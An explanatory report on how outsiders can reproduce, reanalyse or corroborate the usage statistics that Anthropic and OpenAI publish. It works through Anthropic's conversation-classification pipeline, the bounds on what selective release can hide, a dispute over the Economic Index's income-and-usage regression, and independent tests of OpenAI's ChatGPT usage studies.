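# Independent reanalysis of the usage data that AI companies release

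## What AI companies publish about use, and what checking it requires

AI companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI run their models as online services and accumulate records of what users ask and what the models reply. These records, and the summaries companies make from them, are called deployment data or usage data. Several companies now publish figures drawn from this data, such as the tasks people bring to a chatbot, the share of conversations that concern work, and the countries where use is heaviest. For privacy and competitive reasons, they almost never release the conversations themselves, so outsiders can check a figure only by using what the company released with it or data from elsewhere.

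Deployment data could show things that tests before release cannot, such as how much misuse occurs. A laboratory test can show that a model is able to help with a scam, but not how many people ask for that help or how often the company's safeguards detect those requests. In *Clio*, the 2024 paper that introduced Anthropic's system for analysing conversations with its Claude models, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues report that the company's safety classifiers flagged 31% of conversations in a group labelled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. (A classifier is a program, here usually a language model, that sorts each conversation into a category.) The researchers took this low rate, which nobody outside Anthropic could have calculated, as a sign that the classifiers were missing harmful content.

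The same records show how models behave with real users, such as how often they refuse a request or give way when a user pushes back. They could also settle whether a company's public claims are true. This matters outside the company because others build on those claims. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), for example, calibrates an index of how far AI reaches into each occupation partly on Anthropic's usage figures, so an error in those figures would carry over into the index.

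In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that outside researchers need access to interaction logs and safety incident reports because only the companies hold them, and companies have economic reasons to play down what they find there. In their sample of safety and reliability research, only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. The university figure may be low because academics lacked data or because they were interested in other things, and the count does not show which.

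### Reproduction, reanalysis and corroboration

Suppose a company announces that 2% of conversations with its chatbot are requests for medical advice. Reproduction means rerunning the company's method on the same conversations to see whether the result is again 2%. It catches errors in the code and arithmetic. Reanalysis uses the same conversations to answer the same question, with either the same method or a different one, such as a stricter definition of medical advice. It can show that the result depends on how the company counted. Corroboration tests the claim against separately collected data, such as a survey or conversations donated by volunteers.

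Corroboration needs nothing from the company, so it is the most widely available check, but its results are hard to interpret. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) rebuilt one of Anthropic's analyses on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations collected by offering free access to a chatbot. Anthropic had estimated that about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks. The WildChat figure was 0.4%. One of the figures could be wrong, or they could differ because the datasets cover different people. The WildChat dataset was also smaller, and the analysts had to adjust the threshold for counting a task as used.

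### Four levels of release

What a company hands over decides which of these checks an outsider can make.

| Level of release | What outsiders receive | Reproduction | Reanalysis | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | One number, with little or no method | No | No | Yes, if the claim is precise enough to test |
| Aggregate table | Counts or percentages for groups | Only of calculations made from the table | Only of calculations made from the table | Yes |
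| Query access | Aggregate answers to questions that outsiders write | Only if the company reruns its own analysis | Yes, for questions the company agrees to run | Yes |
| Conversation records | The text of individual conversations | Yes, if the full method is public | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat product, spanned several topics. The estimate comes without a sample size or a definition of a topic, so an outsider could only count topics in some other set of conversations and compare. Headline figures also change meaning as they circulate. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a recurring report on how people use Claude, found that 93% of conversations produced an "artifact", a term that covers any main output,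 even a plain explanation. The Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026) changed the claim to 93% of conversations "producing useful outcomes".

The Economic Index is also the main current example of an aggregate table. Each row holds one value of one measure for one place and one breakdown, according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January edition. Microsoft has also released aggregate data. *Working with AI* (2025) drew on about 100,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. Its figures for occupations and work activities are public, but the conversations are not, because of legal and privacy obligations. A reader can use such a table to redo a ranking of countries or fit a different trend line, but not to check whether the classifier put the conversations in the right rows.

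Under query access, outsiders write the questions, the company runs them on its own servers, and the outsiders receive only aggregate answers. Anthropic (2026) piloted this with three research groups. Outsiders can reword one of the company's questions and have it run on the same records, a form of reanalysis that published tables don't allow. Reproduction still depends on the company, because only the company can rerun the original analysis on the original sample. Even a rerun may give different numbers, as Anthropic warns that two runs of its system on the same data will group the conversations differently.

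Companies seldom release conversation records. In December 2025 Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews an AI interviewer conducted with professionals. Li (2026) notes that the company cited the participants' consent to justify the release but did not disclose the full consent process. These transcripts come from a study, while records of ordinary use come mainly from collections like WildChat. An outsider who has the records can attempt every kind of check, but reproducing a result exactly also requires the prompts, the settings and the same version of the model that sorted the records. The company may have since retired that version.

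### How Anthropic turns conversations into percentages

Anthropic produces its usage research with Anthropic Insights, the system called Clio in the 2024 paper. A Claude model reads the conversations so that analysts can see patterns across very many of them without reading any themselves.

The system starts from a random sample of either conversations or Claude's replies. Sampling conversations gives each the same weight, while sampling replies and then keeping one per conversation favours long conversations, since they contain more replies. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations for their general picture of use, which was based on one million Claude.ai conversations from October 17 to 24, 2024. They sampled replies when they compared languages.

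Claude then answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Some are open-ended, such as what task the user wants done, and Claude answers these in a sentence or two, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Others call for a number or a choice from a list, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is, and the system tallies these answers.

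To group the open answers, software converts each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides them into k groups, with k chosen by the analysts. Tamkin and colleagues published their prompts but withheld their values of k, because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means that nobody outside can reproduce the grouping exactly, even on public conversations.

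Next, a Claude model names each group. It receives 50 summaries from inside the group and 50 from just outside, and writes a short title and description that distinguish the group from its neighbors. It then gathers the groups into broader categories, and those into still broader ones. Much of the detail is lost in the process. In the paper's worked examples from WildChat, the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" includes both a question about the load on a graphics processor during model training and a question about concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real".

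Before analysts see anything, the system drops every group below a suppression threshold, which is a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts. A further model check removes groups whose descriptions contain private information. Thresholds differ between releases. A copy of Anthropic's data notes on Baselight, a site that hosts datasets, lists a minimum of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state. The same notes use the label "not_classified" both for values that Anthropic filtered out for privacy and for conversations the classifier could not place, so readers of the table cannot tell the two apart. Suppressed values can sometimes be inferred from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations with 70% in the "low" frustration category and 29% in "medium", which means the remaining conversation must have been "high".

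In 2024 Anthropic tested the pipeline on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written on assigned topics, so the correct categories were known in advance. The conversations covered 15 languages and 20 broad categories. The pipeline put 94% in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. On a comparable set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness when asked to write such material. Staff also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

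Those are good results for the models of 2024, on tests that Anthropic ran itself. Anthropic now cautions that the accuracy figures come from questions about a conversation's topic, and that the original paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Many of the questions an overseer would want to ask are of these untested kinds. The 1-to-5 concern score is a partial exception, because it correlated at 0.84 with staff ratings of the same conversations. This supports using the score to rank conversations, as the paper did, more than using it to count harmful ones.

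A classifier can be accurate overall and still be badly wrong about rare categories. If 1% of conversations are misuse, and a classifier flags all of these but also 1% of the harmless ones, it labels 99% of conversations correctly. But the measured misuse rate is about 2%, double the true rate.

### Where the company's choices enter

Even if the classifier made no errors, the company would still shape the result by deciding which products and users to include, what time window to sample, what to filter out, how to define the categories, where to set the thresholds, and whether to publish.

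The choice of product can change a figure more than anything else on the list. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) cites Anthropic's September 2025 finding that 77% of sampled conversations through its API (which lets other companies build Claude into their software) followed "automation" patterns, in which the user hands over a task with little further input. Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition of the Index that the share on Claude.ai was 45%, down four points from the previous edition. Whether people mostly use Claude to replace work or to assist with it therefore depends on the product. The 2024 paper published results only for the consumer product, and Strauss and colleagues criticise it for leaving out all business customers.

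The dates a sample covers affect its results because use varies with the calendar. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) attributed part of the fall to students being on winter break in its March edition. In the June edition, the company reported that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. It also reported that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Every earlier edition used a seven-day sample. The June edition sampled continuously, which removes much of this problem, and the company's own finer data showed how large the problem could be.

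Filtering usage data shrinks the total from which shares are calculated. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) shows the effect using Anthropic's public data. The work activities in its benchmark account for 31.3% of the Claude usage that Anthropic could classify and that matches two versions of the American occupational database. They account for 27.4% of all usage, since the total is larger when it includes the roughly one-eighth of usage that the filters remove. The paper reports both figures, but when a company publishes only one, readers need to know which total it used.

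Categories depend on the wording of the question. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a criticism of Claude's conduct in every conversation, the model will always supply one, even where Claude behaved well. The prompts that name the groups also bias the results towards harm, because they tell the model to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic wrote them for finding abuse, where a false alarm matters little. In published figures they can make harm look more common or more serious than it is, so errors of this kind do not favour the company.

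Thresholds remove rare uses from the data. For the task figures in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Anthropic counts a task only if it has at least 100 observations, about 0.0025% of traffic. That threshold is low for office work but may exclude dangerous requests, which can matter a great deal even if there are few of them. Tamkin and colleagues concede that their system cannot find a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic can see more about misuse than its published method allows it to report, because for its own safety investigations it turns the thresholds off and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff have this access.

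The decision whether to publish comes last and is the hardest for outsiders to observe, because they can notice a gap in a published table but not an analysis that a company ran and shelved. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to withhold usage data even when releasing it would serve the public, because rivals could learn about a company's customers from it.

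### What selective release can hide

Selective release means publishing some data or results and withholding others, for whatever reason, good or bad. Its worst possible effect on a percentage has an exact size. Let f be the fraction of all conversations that a release covers, and p the share of those released conversations that fall in some category, say misuse. Let q be the share of misuse among the withheld conversations, which outsiders do not know. The share in the whole is then

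pf + q(1 − f).

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between pf and pf + (1 − f).

Suppose misuse makes up 2% of the released conversations (p) and the release covers 52% of all conversations (f), figures chosen only for illustration. The released misuse is then 0.02 × 0.52, or 1.04% of all conversations. Total misuse is 1.04% if the withheld 48% contain none, and 49.04% if they are all misuse. A reader who sees "2%" in the release therefore knows only that the true share is between those two figures.

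Reanalysis of the released part cannot narrow this range. Suppose a careful reanalysis finds that the company's classifier missed cases and that p should be 3%. The range moves to between 1.56% and 49.56%, but it is still 48 points wide because its width is 1 − f, which does not depend on p. A company with no misuse in its withheld conversations could publish the same files as a company whose withheld conversations were all misuse, so reanalyzing the files cannot distinguish the two companies.

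The upper limit is implausible, since it would mean that half of all chatbot conversations are misuse, but the released data alone cannot rule it out. An auditor with access to the withheld conversations might establish that misuse among them is no higher than 10%, which would lower the upper limit to 5.84%. Or the company might show that it chose the released conversations at random from all of them, in which case p is an ordinary sample estimate and the worst case can be set aside. Random sampling within one product does not help if the company deliberately left out its other products. The risk of error is greatest when the reason for withholding data is related to the category being measured, as when a company withholds descriptions of how users got around its safeguards and the question is how much misuse there was.

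Even a small gap in the data matters when the behaviour is rare. If a company releases 96% of conversations and p is again 2%, the true share could be anywhere from 1.92% to 5.92%, and the upper limit is nearly three times the published figure. Calculating any of these limits requires f, so the company has to state how many conversations it had before exclusions.

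## Anthropic's Economic Index: an outsider reruns the country comparison

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that differences in income explain much of why some countries use Claude more than others. Six days later Ilan Strauss, of the AI Disclosures Project, published a reanalysis that disputed this. Strauss, also the lead author of *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used the tables that Anthropic releases with its Economic Index. Anthropic chose what went into the tables, but Strauss needed no permission to analyse them, and the company could not stop him from publishing the results.

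### What the Index has released

The Index began in February 2025 with a table that matched Claude.ai conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Anthropic added figures for more than 150 countries in the third edition. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic still listed the June edition as the latest.

| Edition | Period sampled | Products | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
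| February 2025 | Around January 2025 | Claude.ai | Work tasks; automation against augmentation |
| March 2025 | Around March 2025 | Claude.ai | Finer groups of requests |
| September 2025 | August 4–11, 2025 | Claude.ai, API | Countries and US states |
| January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | Claude.ai, API | Purpose, length and success of tasks; autonomy given to Claude; education level of the text |
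| March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai, API | Choice of model; time since the user signed up |
| June 2026 | Continuous, including April and May 2026 | Chat and Cowork combined, API | Type of output; monthly tables; a linked survey of users |

The January and March 2026 editions each used a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records. Anthropic (2025) publishes the data under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, and the code under the similarly permissive MIT licence. According to the data notes on Baselight, the raw file for the third edition holds counts and percentages, and a released script calculates the indices from them, so outsiders can rerun that calculation.

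The tables have also become easier to use. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched a connector that lets people query the data through Claude, and Coverdale (2026) published *aieconindex*, an independent package for loading the data into the statistical language R.

Changes of method make the editions hard to compare. Anthropic classified conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 for the September 2025 edition and with Sonnet 4.5 for the next one. Between the two, the share of Claude.ai conversations classed as "augmentation", in which the user and the model work on a task together, rose five percentage points to 52%. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have caused the shift, and notes that different models can classify conversations differently, though the effects tend to be modest. Measuring how much of the rise came from the new classifier would require running both models on the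 same conversations, which only Anthropic can do.

The products changed too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits a job into many small API calls, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks, so as Claude Code grew, coding spread over more task categories in the March 2026 edition. In the June edition, Anthropic combined ordinary chats with Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude does largely by itself, so the "conversations" cover a wider range of work than those in the first edition.

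Anthropic had estimated from a sample of 100,000 conversations that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. A sample of a million includes many more rare tasks, and counting them all would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic left out tasks that made up less than 0.02% of the sample. It explains in a footnote that it chose this cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result, so the match between the two estimates is not evidence that 1.8 is right.

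### Strauss's three lines

The country comparison uses the Anthropic AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark's score of 2.1 means that its share of Claude use is about twice its share of that population.

In the January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues compared this score with GDP per head. They found that 1% more income per head goes with about 0.7% more Claude use per head. The 0.7 is the slope of a straight line fitted to the countries' data, with both quantities on logarithmic scales. At that slope, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60% more per head. They concluded that uneven adoption "remains well-explained by GDP per capita".

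The usual measure of how well a line explains the data is R², the share of the variation in Claude use between countries that the line accounts for. R² would be 100% if every country sat exactly on the line, and 0% if knowing a country's income didn't help predict its Claude use. A steep line can still have a low R² if countries lie far above and below it.

Strauss objected that a single line assumes income matters in the same way everywhere. In *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), he divided the countries by income into three groups of nearly equal size and fitted a separate line to each. His fullest results are in the project's code repository, where *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* lists the slopes for two editions of the data, with standard errors in parentheses. The true slope probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

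| Countries | Slope, August 2025 | R² | Slope, November 2025 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 (0.04) | 71% | 0.71 (0.06) | 56% |
| Low income | 0.76 (0.19) | 30% | 0.85 (0.18) | 37% |
| Middle income | 0.44 (0.18) | 14% | 0.44 (0.16), without the Seychelles | 17% |
| Middle income, with the Seychelles | – | – | 0.73 (0.44) | 7% |
| High income | 0.63 (0.20) | 21% | 0.67 (0.16) | 33% |

The top row reproduces Anthropic's slope of about 0.7. Strauss's argument depends on the middle group, where the slope falls to 0.44 and income explains only 17% of the variation. At that slope, a country twice as rich would use Claude only about 36% more. Strauss concluded that education, internet access, language, regulation or the popularity of ChatGPT may matter more than income in these countries.

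### Why splitting the sample lowers R²

R² depends on how widely incomes vary as well as on how closely countries follow the line. For a straight line it equals

b²V / (b²V + s²),

where b is the slope, V is the variance of income on the logarithmic scale, and s² is the variance of the countries' distances from the line. Splitting the sample by income makes V much smaller within each group but leaves s² about the same. Statisticians call this range restriction. It lowers R² even when one line fits every country equally well.

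In the August data, R² for all countries was 71%, so the ratio of b²V to s² was 71 to 29. If countries were spaced evenly along the income scale, each group would cover a third of the range and have a ninth of the income variance, so the ratio would drop to 7.9 to 29 and R² to 21%. Strauss's three groups had values of 30%, 14% and 21%, which average 22%. A single worldwide line would therefore have produced almost exactly the drop he found. Strauss noticed that the fit worsened in every group and called it a statistical paradox, but he did not consider the narrower range of incomes as the cause.

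The middle group still has the lowest R² of the three. Based on Strauss's standard errors, R² there would have been about 29%, rather than the 14% he found, if the slope had matched the worldwide 0.69 and the incomes and scatter had stayed the same. The narrower range of incomes therefore accounts for most of the fall from 71%, and the lower slope accounts for the rest.

The evidence that the slope is lower is weak. With a standard error of 0.16, the November estimate of 0.44 is compatible with any true slope from about 0.12 to 0.76, a range that includes Anthropic's 0.7. The figures in Strauss's table also provide little evidence that the three groups have different slopes. By a standard test, if all countries shared one slope, differences at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time in data like November's and nearly half the time in data like August's.

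Strauss regards the estimate as stable because both editions gave 0.44. That agreement makes random error in sampling conversations a less likely explanation for the estimate. But the editions cover mostly the same countries three months apart, and if people in a country preferred ChatGPT in August, they probably still did in November. The second result therefore only partly confirms the first.

He also tried partial pooling, which estimates a slope for each group but pulls the three slopes towards a common value, more strongly when there is little evidence that they differ. He reports that the pull was "very strong". This agrees with the test above, although three groups are too few for partial pooling to establish whether the slopes differ.

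An earlier web version of the analysis, *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026), argued more boldly that middle-income countries were adopting AI "beyond what their wealth would predict" and could speed up adoption through education and infrastructure without waiting to get richer. A flatter slope describes how use changes with income within the group, so it cannot establish whether the group as a whole uses AI more than expected. The regressions also contained no measure of education or infrastructure. Strauss stresses that much of the world's population lives in middle-income countries, but he notes that the data leave out China and that India and Indonesia fall in his low-income group.

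With either one line or three, Strauss is right that something other than income causes most of the variation in Claude use among countries with similar incomes. He points out that Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts, while the Gulf states lag despite their wealth. Anthropic's "well-explained" is fair for the world as a whole, where the poorest and richest countries differ enormously, but it would mislead a Brazilian government that wanted to know why its citizens use Claude more or less than Malaysians do.

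### One country that changes the answer

The Seychelles had a usage score many times higher than that of any comparable country. Because the fitted line minimizes squared distances, one extreme point can strongly influence it. With the Seychelles included, the slope for middle-income countries is 0.73, almost the same as for the whole world, but the standard error is so large that the slope could easily be zero. Without the Seychelles, the slope falls to 0.44 but is clearly above zero.

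Strauss published results with and without the Seychelles, so readers can see how much depends on one country out of 38. But he used both versions against Anthropic. His repository calls the middle-income relationship "non-existent", partly based on the version that includes the Seychelles, where the result is not statistically significant. When he removes the country, as he argues one should, a relationship appears, though it is weaker than the worldwide one if the estimate is right.

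Strauss also wrote that Anthropic should have removed the Seychelles. According to a note in the January report, Appel and colleagues did exclude the country from all their geographic analyses, because much of its traffic during the sampling week was abusive. They excluded Wyoming from the state comparisons for the same reason. But the Seychelles remained in the data Strauss downloaded, and his November row for all countries appears to include it, since the row's count of 116 equals the total of the three groups with the Seychelles counted. Its inclusion probably explains part of the fall in the worldwide R² from 71% to 56%.

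Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is good because it concerns the quality of the traffic and would apply wherever the country fell on the chart. Removing a country only because it lies far from the line would guarantee a better fit. Outsiders cannot check this reason, because the tables do not show how much of the traffic was abusive or how much abusive traffic remains in other countries' figures. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by marking excluded places in the data file.

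### Growth, and the claim about inequality

Appel and colleagues also reported that the concentration of Claude use across countries was "essentially unchanged" between August and November 2025. They relied on the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when use per head is equal everywhere, to 1, when one place has all of it. Strauss replied that such a measure can look stable over a short period while countries grow at different rates. He calculated the growth of the median country in each group, leaving out the Seychelles:

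- high-income countries: 26%
- middle-income countries: 14%
- low-income countries: 22%

Strauss called these figures "by no means conclusive", with good reason. They compare one week with another, give tiny countries the same weight as large ones, and have no margins of error. The usage index also measures shares, so if he calculated growth from it, a rise means that a country's usage grew relative to other countries', whether or not total usage grew.

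The next edition gave some support to his doubts about the Gini figure. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that inequality between countries had risen slightly since August 2025, and that the 20 countries with the heaviest use per head had increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%. Anthropic did not divide countries by income, so these figures do not test his finding that middle-income countries grew slowest. The same edition also shows the risk of reading much into three months of data. In January Anthropic had estimated that US states would reach equal use per head in two to five years, but by March its estimate was five to nine years.

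Strauss also criticized the Financial Times, which had covered the January report under the headline "Rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns". The article quoted Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who said that living standards could diverge if productivity gains appear in the places that adopt AI early. Strauss considered the quotation reasonable but pointed out that the underlying research had not estimated any effect of Claude use on a country's productivity, wages or output. A link between income and use in one week cannot show that use will make rich countries richer.

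He is right about the evidence, but Anthropic had raised the concern before the newspaper did. In September 2025 it wrote that the country pattern raised "a question of economic divergence" and compared AI with electrification. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) covered that edition as a sign that the benefits of AI might go mostly to the wealthy. Anthropic ended its January report by asking whether AI would narrow or widen the gaps between countries. The newspaper's headline presented that open question as something closer to a finding.

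Strauss similarly blurs the distinction between correlation and causation when he asks in his blog post whether income drives AI adoption, "as Anthropic Claims". Appel and colleagues had written that they did not know whether income drives adoption or stands in for other conditions. They claimed that income and use are correlated, and Strauss's global results agree with that.

### What the tables could not settle

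Much of the dispute is about how to interpret Claude use, which a regression on Anthropic's tables can't resolve. Low use of Claude in a country may mean that people there use little AI, or that they use ChatGPT. Strauss notes that Claude use fell in Brazil and Thailand between August and November 2025, which could reflect less use of AI or more use of a rival product. Researchers would need figures from OpenAI and other companies, or a survey that asked people about every AI product they use, to distinguish between these explanations.

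Users' locations are also uncertain. Anthropic assigns each conversation to a country by its IP address. VPNs and hosting services can disguise where a user is, so Anthropic drops traffic that its geolocation provider identifies as coming from them. Strauss suspected that such traffic explained the Seychelles figure. The tables do not show how many conversations the filter removed from each country or how many it missed, so an outsider cannot tell whether smaller distortions of the same kind remain.

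The country tables also cover only Claude.ai, but AI's effect on national productivity may depend more on how companies build it into their operations. Appel and colleagues found that 74% of API use was for work, compared with 46% on Claude.ai. A country whose firms use Claude heavily through the API could therefore score low on the usage index. Strauss could not test whether the link with income is stronger or weaker among businesses, because Anthropic published no country breakdown for the API.

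Excluding countries with fewer than 200 conversations could also affect the slope. A small, poor country reaches that minimum only if its people use Claude unusually often for their income, so the poor countries in Anthropic's charts tend to be heavier users than poor countries in general. This makes the line flatter than it would be with every country included, and dividing the countries into income groups does not correct it.

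Classifier errors could not have affected the regression that Strauss reran, since it requires only the number of conversations from each country. They could affect the report's other findings about countries, such as the finding that coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer ones. Anthropic checked its new Claude.ai classifiers against a human researcher's judgments on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback. It described the classifiers as "directionally accurate" and acknowledged that the transcripts were not fully representative. If a classifier recognizes homework less reliably in some languages than in others, some of the differences between countries could be false, and checking this would require access to the conversations.

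The main text of the March and June 2026 editions does not mention Strauss's analysis or repeat the regression of use on income. The June edition's continuous sampling should make growth figures more reliable, but Anthropic presents it as a way to follow daily and hourly patterns.

Other researchers have typically used the Index as an input to work on a different question, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* does. Anthropic cites another example, a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that used the Index's division between automation and augmentation to analyse changes in the labour market. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, which used WildChat conversations, came closer to checking the underlying classifications.

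## ChatGPT and Claude usage reports tested against conversations collected elsewhere

Strauss could recalculate Anthropic's tables but could not see the conversations behind them. Other researchers have paid users to donate their chat histories, gathered conversations that people shared in public, and studied the logs of free chatbots whose users consented to recording. This work is corroboration, since none of it uses the conversations that the companies analysed. Much of it concerns ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI lets users download a complete record of their conversations.

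### OpenAI's study of consumer use

In September 2025 OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham, the Harvard economist David Deming and others. More than 700 million people, about 10% of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT each week by the end of July 2025, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most messages asked for practical help, information or writing. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the 2.6 billion daily messages.

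*Where can AI be used?* (2026), which compares the methods of three AI companies, reports that OpenAI's study sampled about a million conversations. OpenAI used GPT-5 mini, one of its smaller models, to match each conversation to a work activity in O*NET, then reported the results in broad groups. Anthropic uses O*NET's much narrower tasks, so readers have to convert one scheme into the other before comparing the two companies.

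OpenAI checked its classifiers on public chat logs and found them accurate on the main questions, such as whether a message concerned work. Using public logs avoids having staff read customers' messages, but the classifiers' accuracy could differ on ChatGPT if its ordinary users write differently from the people in those logs.

The study covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, which leaves out business, enterprise and education accounts and all API traffic. OpenAI also excluded people who use ChatGPT without logging in, users under 18, users who had opted out of training, and deleted or banned accounts. Privacy justifies some of these exclusions, but they limit what the percentages mean. The 73% non-work share applies to consumer plans, and the share for all ChatGPT use is presumably lower, since companies buy business accounts for work. The sample is also a poor guide to misuse, because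 accounts can be banned for it.

To compare use across occupations and education levels, the researchers matched accounts to outside records in a "data clean room", a restricted computing environment that releases only group totals. This protects users but prevents outsiders from redoing the matching or trying a different definition of an occupation.

OpenAI has published its category definitions and classification prompts. It has since added Signals, a set of aggregate figures on ChatGPT use, and a 2026 report on India. It has not released the conversations, so outsiders can apply its method only to conversations from other sources.

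### The enterprise report

On August 11, 2026, OpenAI published a report on how companies use ChatGPT, which described a "frontier gap" between firms that use AI and firms that are falling behind. In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) pointed to a small table on page 35 of the report. There, OpenAI reported that after controlling for other factors, it found no significant relationship between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees use ChatGPT, measured in messages and in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces.

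The revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT, as Fortune clarified in a correction to its article, so the table cannot show whether ChatGPT raised any company's revenue. At most, it is evidence that companies with higher revenue per employee did not go on to use ChatGPT more heavily than otherwise similar companies.

Forlini asks why OpenAI did not extend the comparison to the period after adoption, which is what a company deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT would want to know. OpenAI may have lacked the later revenue data, or it may have run the analysis and not published it. OpenAI did disclose the null result, so on that point the criticism is about how prominently OpenAI reported it. Forlini found other unflattering details in the charts. Total use within companies was flat from about October to December 2025, and the most senior employees sent the fewest messages.

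Three of the report's five authors were OpenAI employees. The other two, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania, were academics who worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI, according to a footnote. Holtz and Tambe may have worked without interference, but OpenAI was paying them, so they were not independent in the sense needed to check its claims.

### Conversations donated by 1,252 users

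Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) independently tested OpenAI's consumer study in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper with the same main title. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT was growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries, but the earlier donation studies had covered only Europe and the United States.

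The researchers recruited users through Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Participants downloaded their full chat history with ChatGPT's export function, and a script on their computer removed names and contact details before the upload. They also gave their age and gender, which OpenAI had to infer from names for its India report. The histories run from December 2022 to February 2026. OpenAI did not choose the participants or the questions, and the researchers did not need its permission to publish.

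Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reused the companies' categories to make their results comparable. They used GPT-5 mini with OpenAI's published prompt to sort each conversation into one of OpenAI's 24 topics. The model also labelled messages as "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (requesting a piece of work) or "expressing" (sharing feelings or reflections). The researchers used a question from Anthropic's January 2026 Index to divide the conversations into work, coursework and personal use.

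The donated conversations support OpenAI's claim that most consumer use is not for work. Personal use ranged from 55% of conversations in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil, and work accounted for about a fifth overall. The mix of topics was also close to OpenAI's worldwide figures, though the donors asked for information and writing slightly more often and for technical help less often. Differences between men and women in India broadly matched those OpenAI found by inferring gender from names, but few of these differences were statistically reliable. Across the whole study, only 4 of the 21 demographic differences that initially looked significant remained so after correction for the number of comparisons.

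The exact share of use that is for work is harder to confirm. In India, work accounted for 18.5% of conversations, compared with 27% of messages worldwide in OpenAI's study. Many of the participants in India were students or gig workers, and fewer held salaried office jobs than in the general population, so their figure would probably be lower even if OpenAI's was correct. The share of conversations will also differ from the share of messages, even for the same users, if work conversations are longer or shorter than others.

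The findings differ more clearly on how use is changing. OpenAI reported a shift towards asking. Among the donors, asking declined gradually, while expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth. The researchers compared the first three active months of 449 people with their last three. The expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points and the asking share fell by 10.6, so new kinds of users cannot explain the change.

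Classifier error might explain some of the growth in expressing. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's labels. The researcher agreed with only 35% of the model's "expressing" labels, and the model identified 78% of the conversations that the researcher labelled expressing. At those error rates, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9% (0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78). The model's usual mistake was to label a request for help as expressing because the user had included something personal, such as symptoms or a family problem. The growth may therefore reflect people giving more personal context with ordinary requests. OpenAI also defined the category differently, as whatever is neither asking nor doing, so the two trends do not measure quite the same thing.

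In the same hand check, GPT-5 mini did better on Anthropic's question about whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. It agreed with the researcher on 88% of conversations, and its most common error was to label personal conversations as work. This is useful outside evidence that the question is workable, but it does not measure how accurately Claude answers it on Claude's own traffic.

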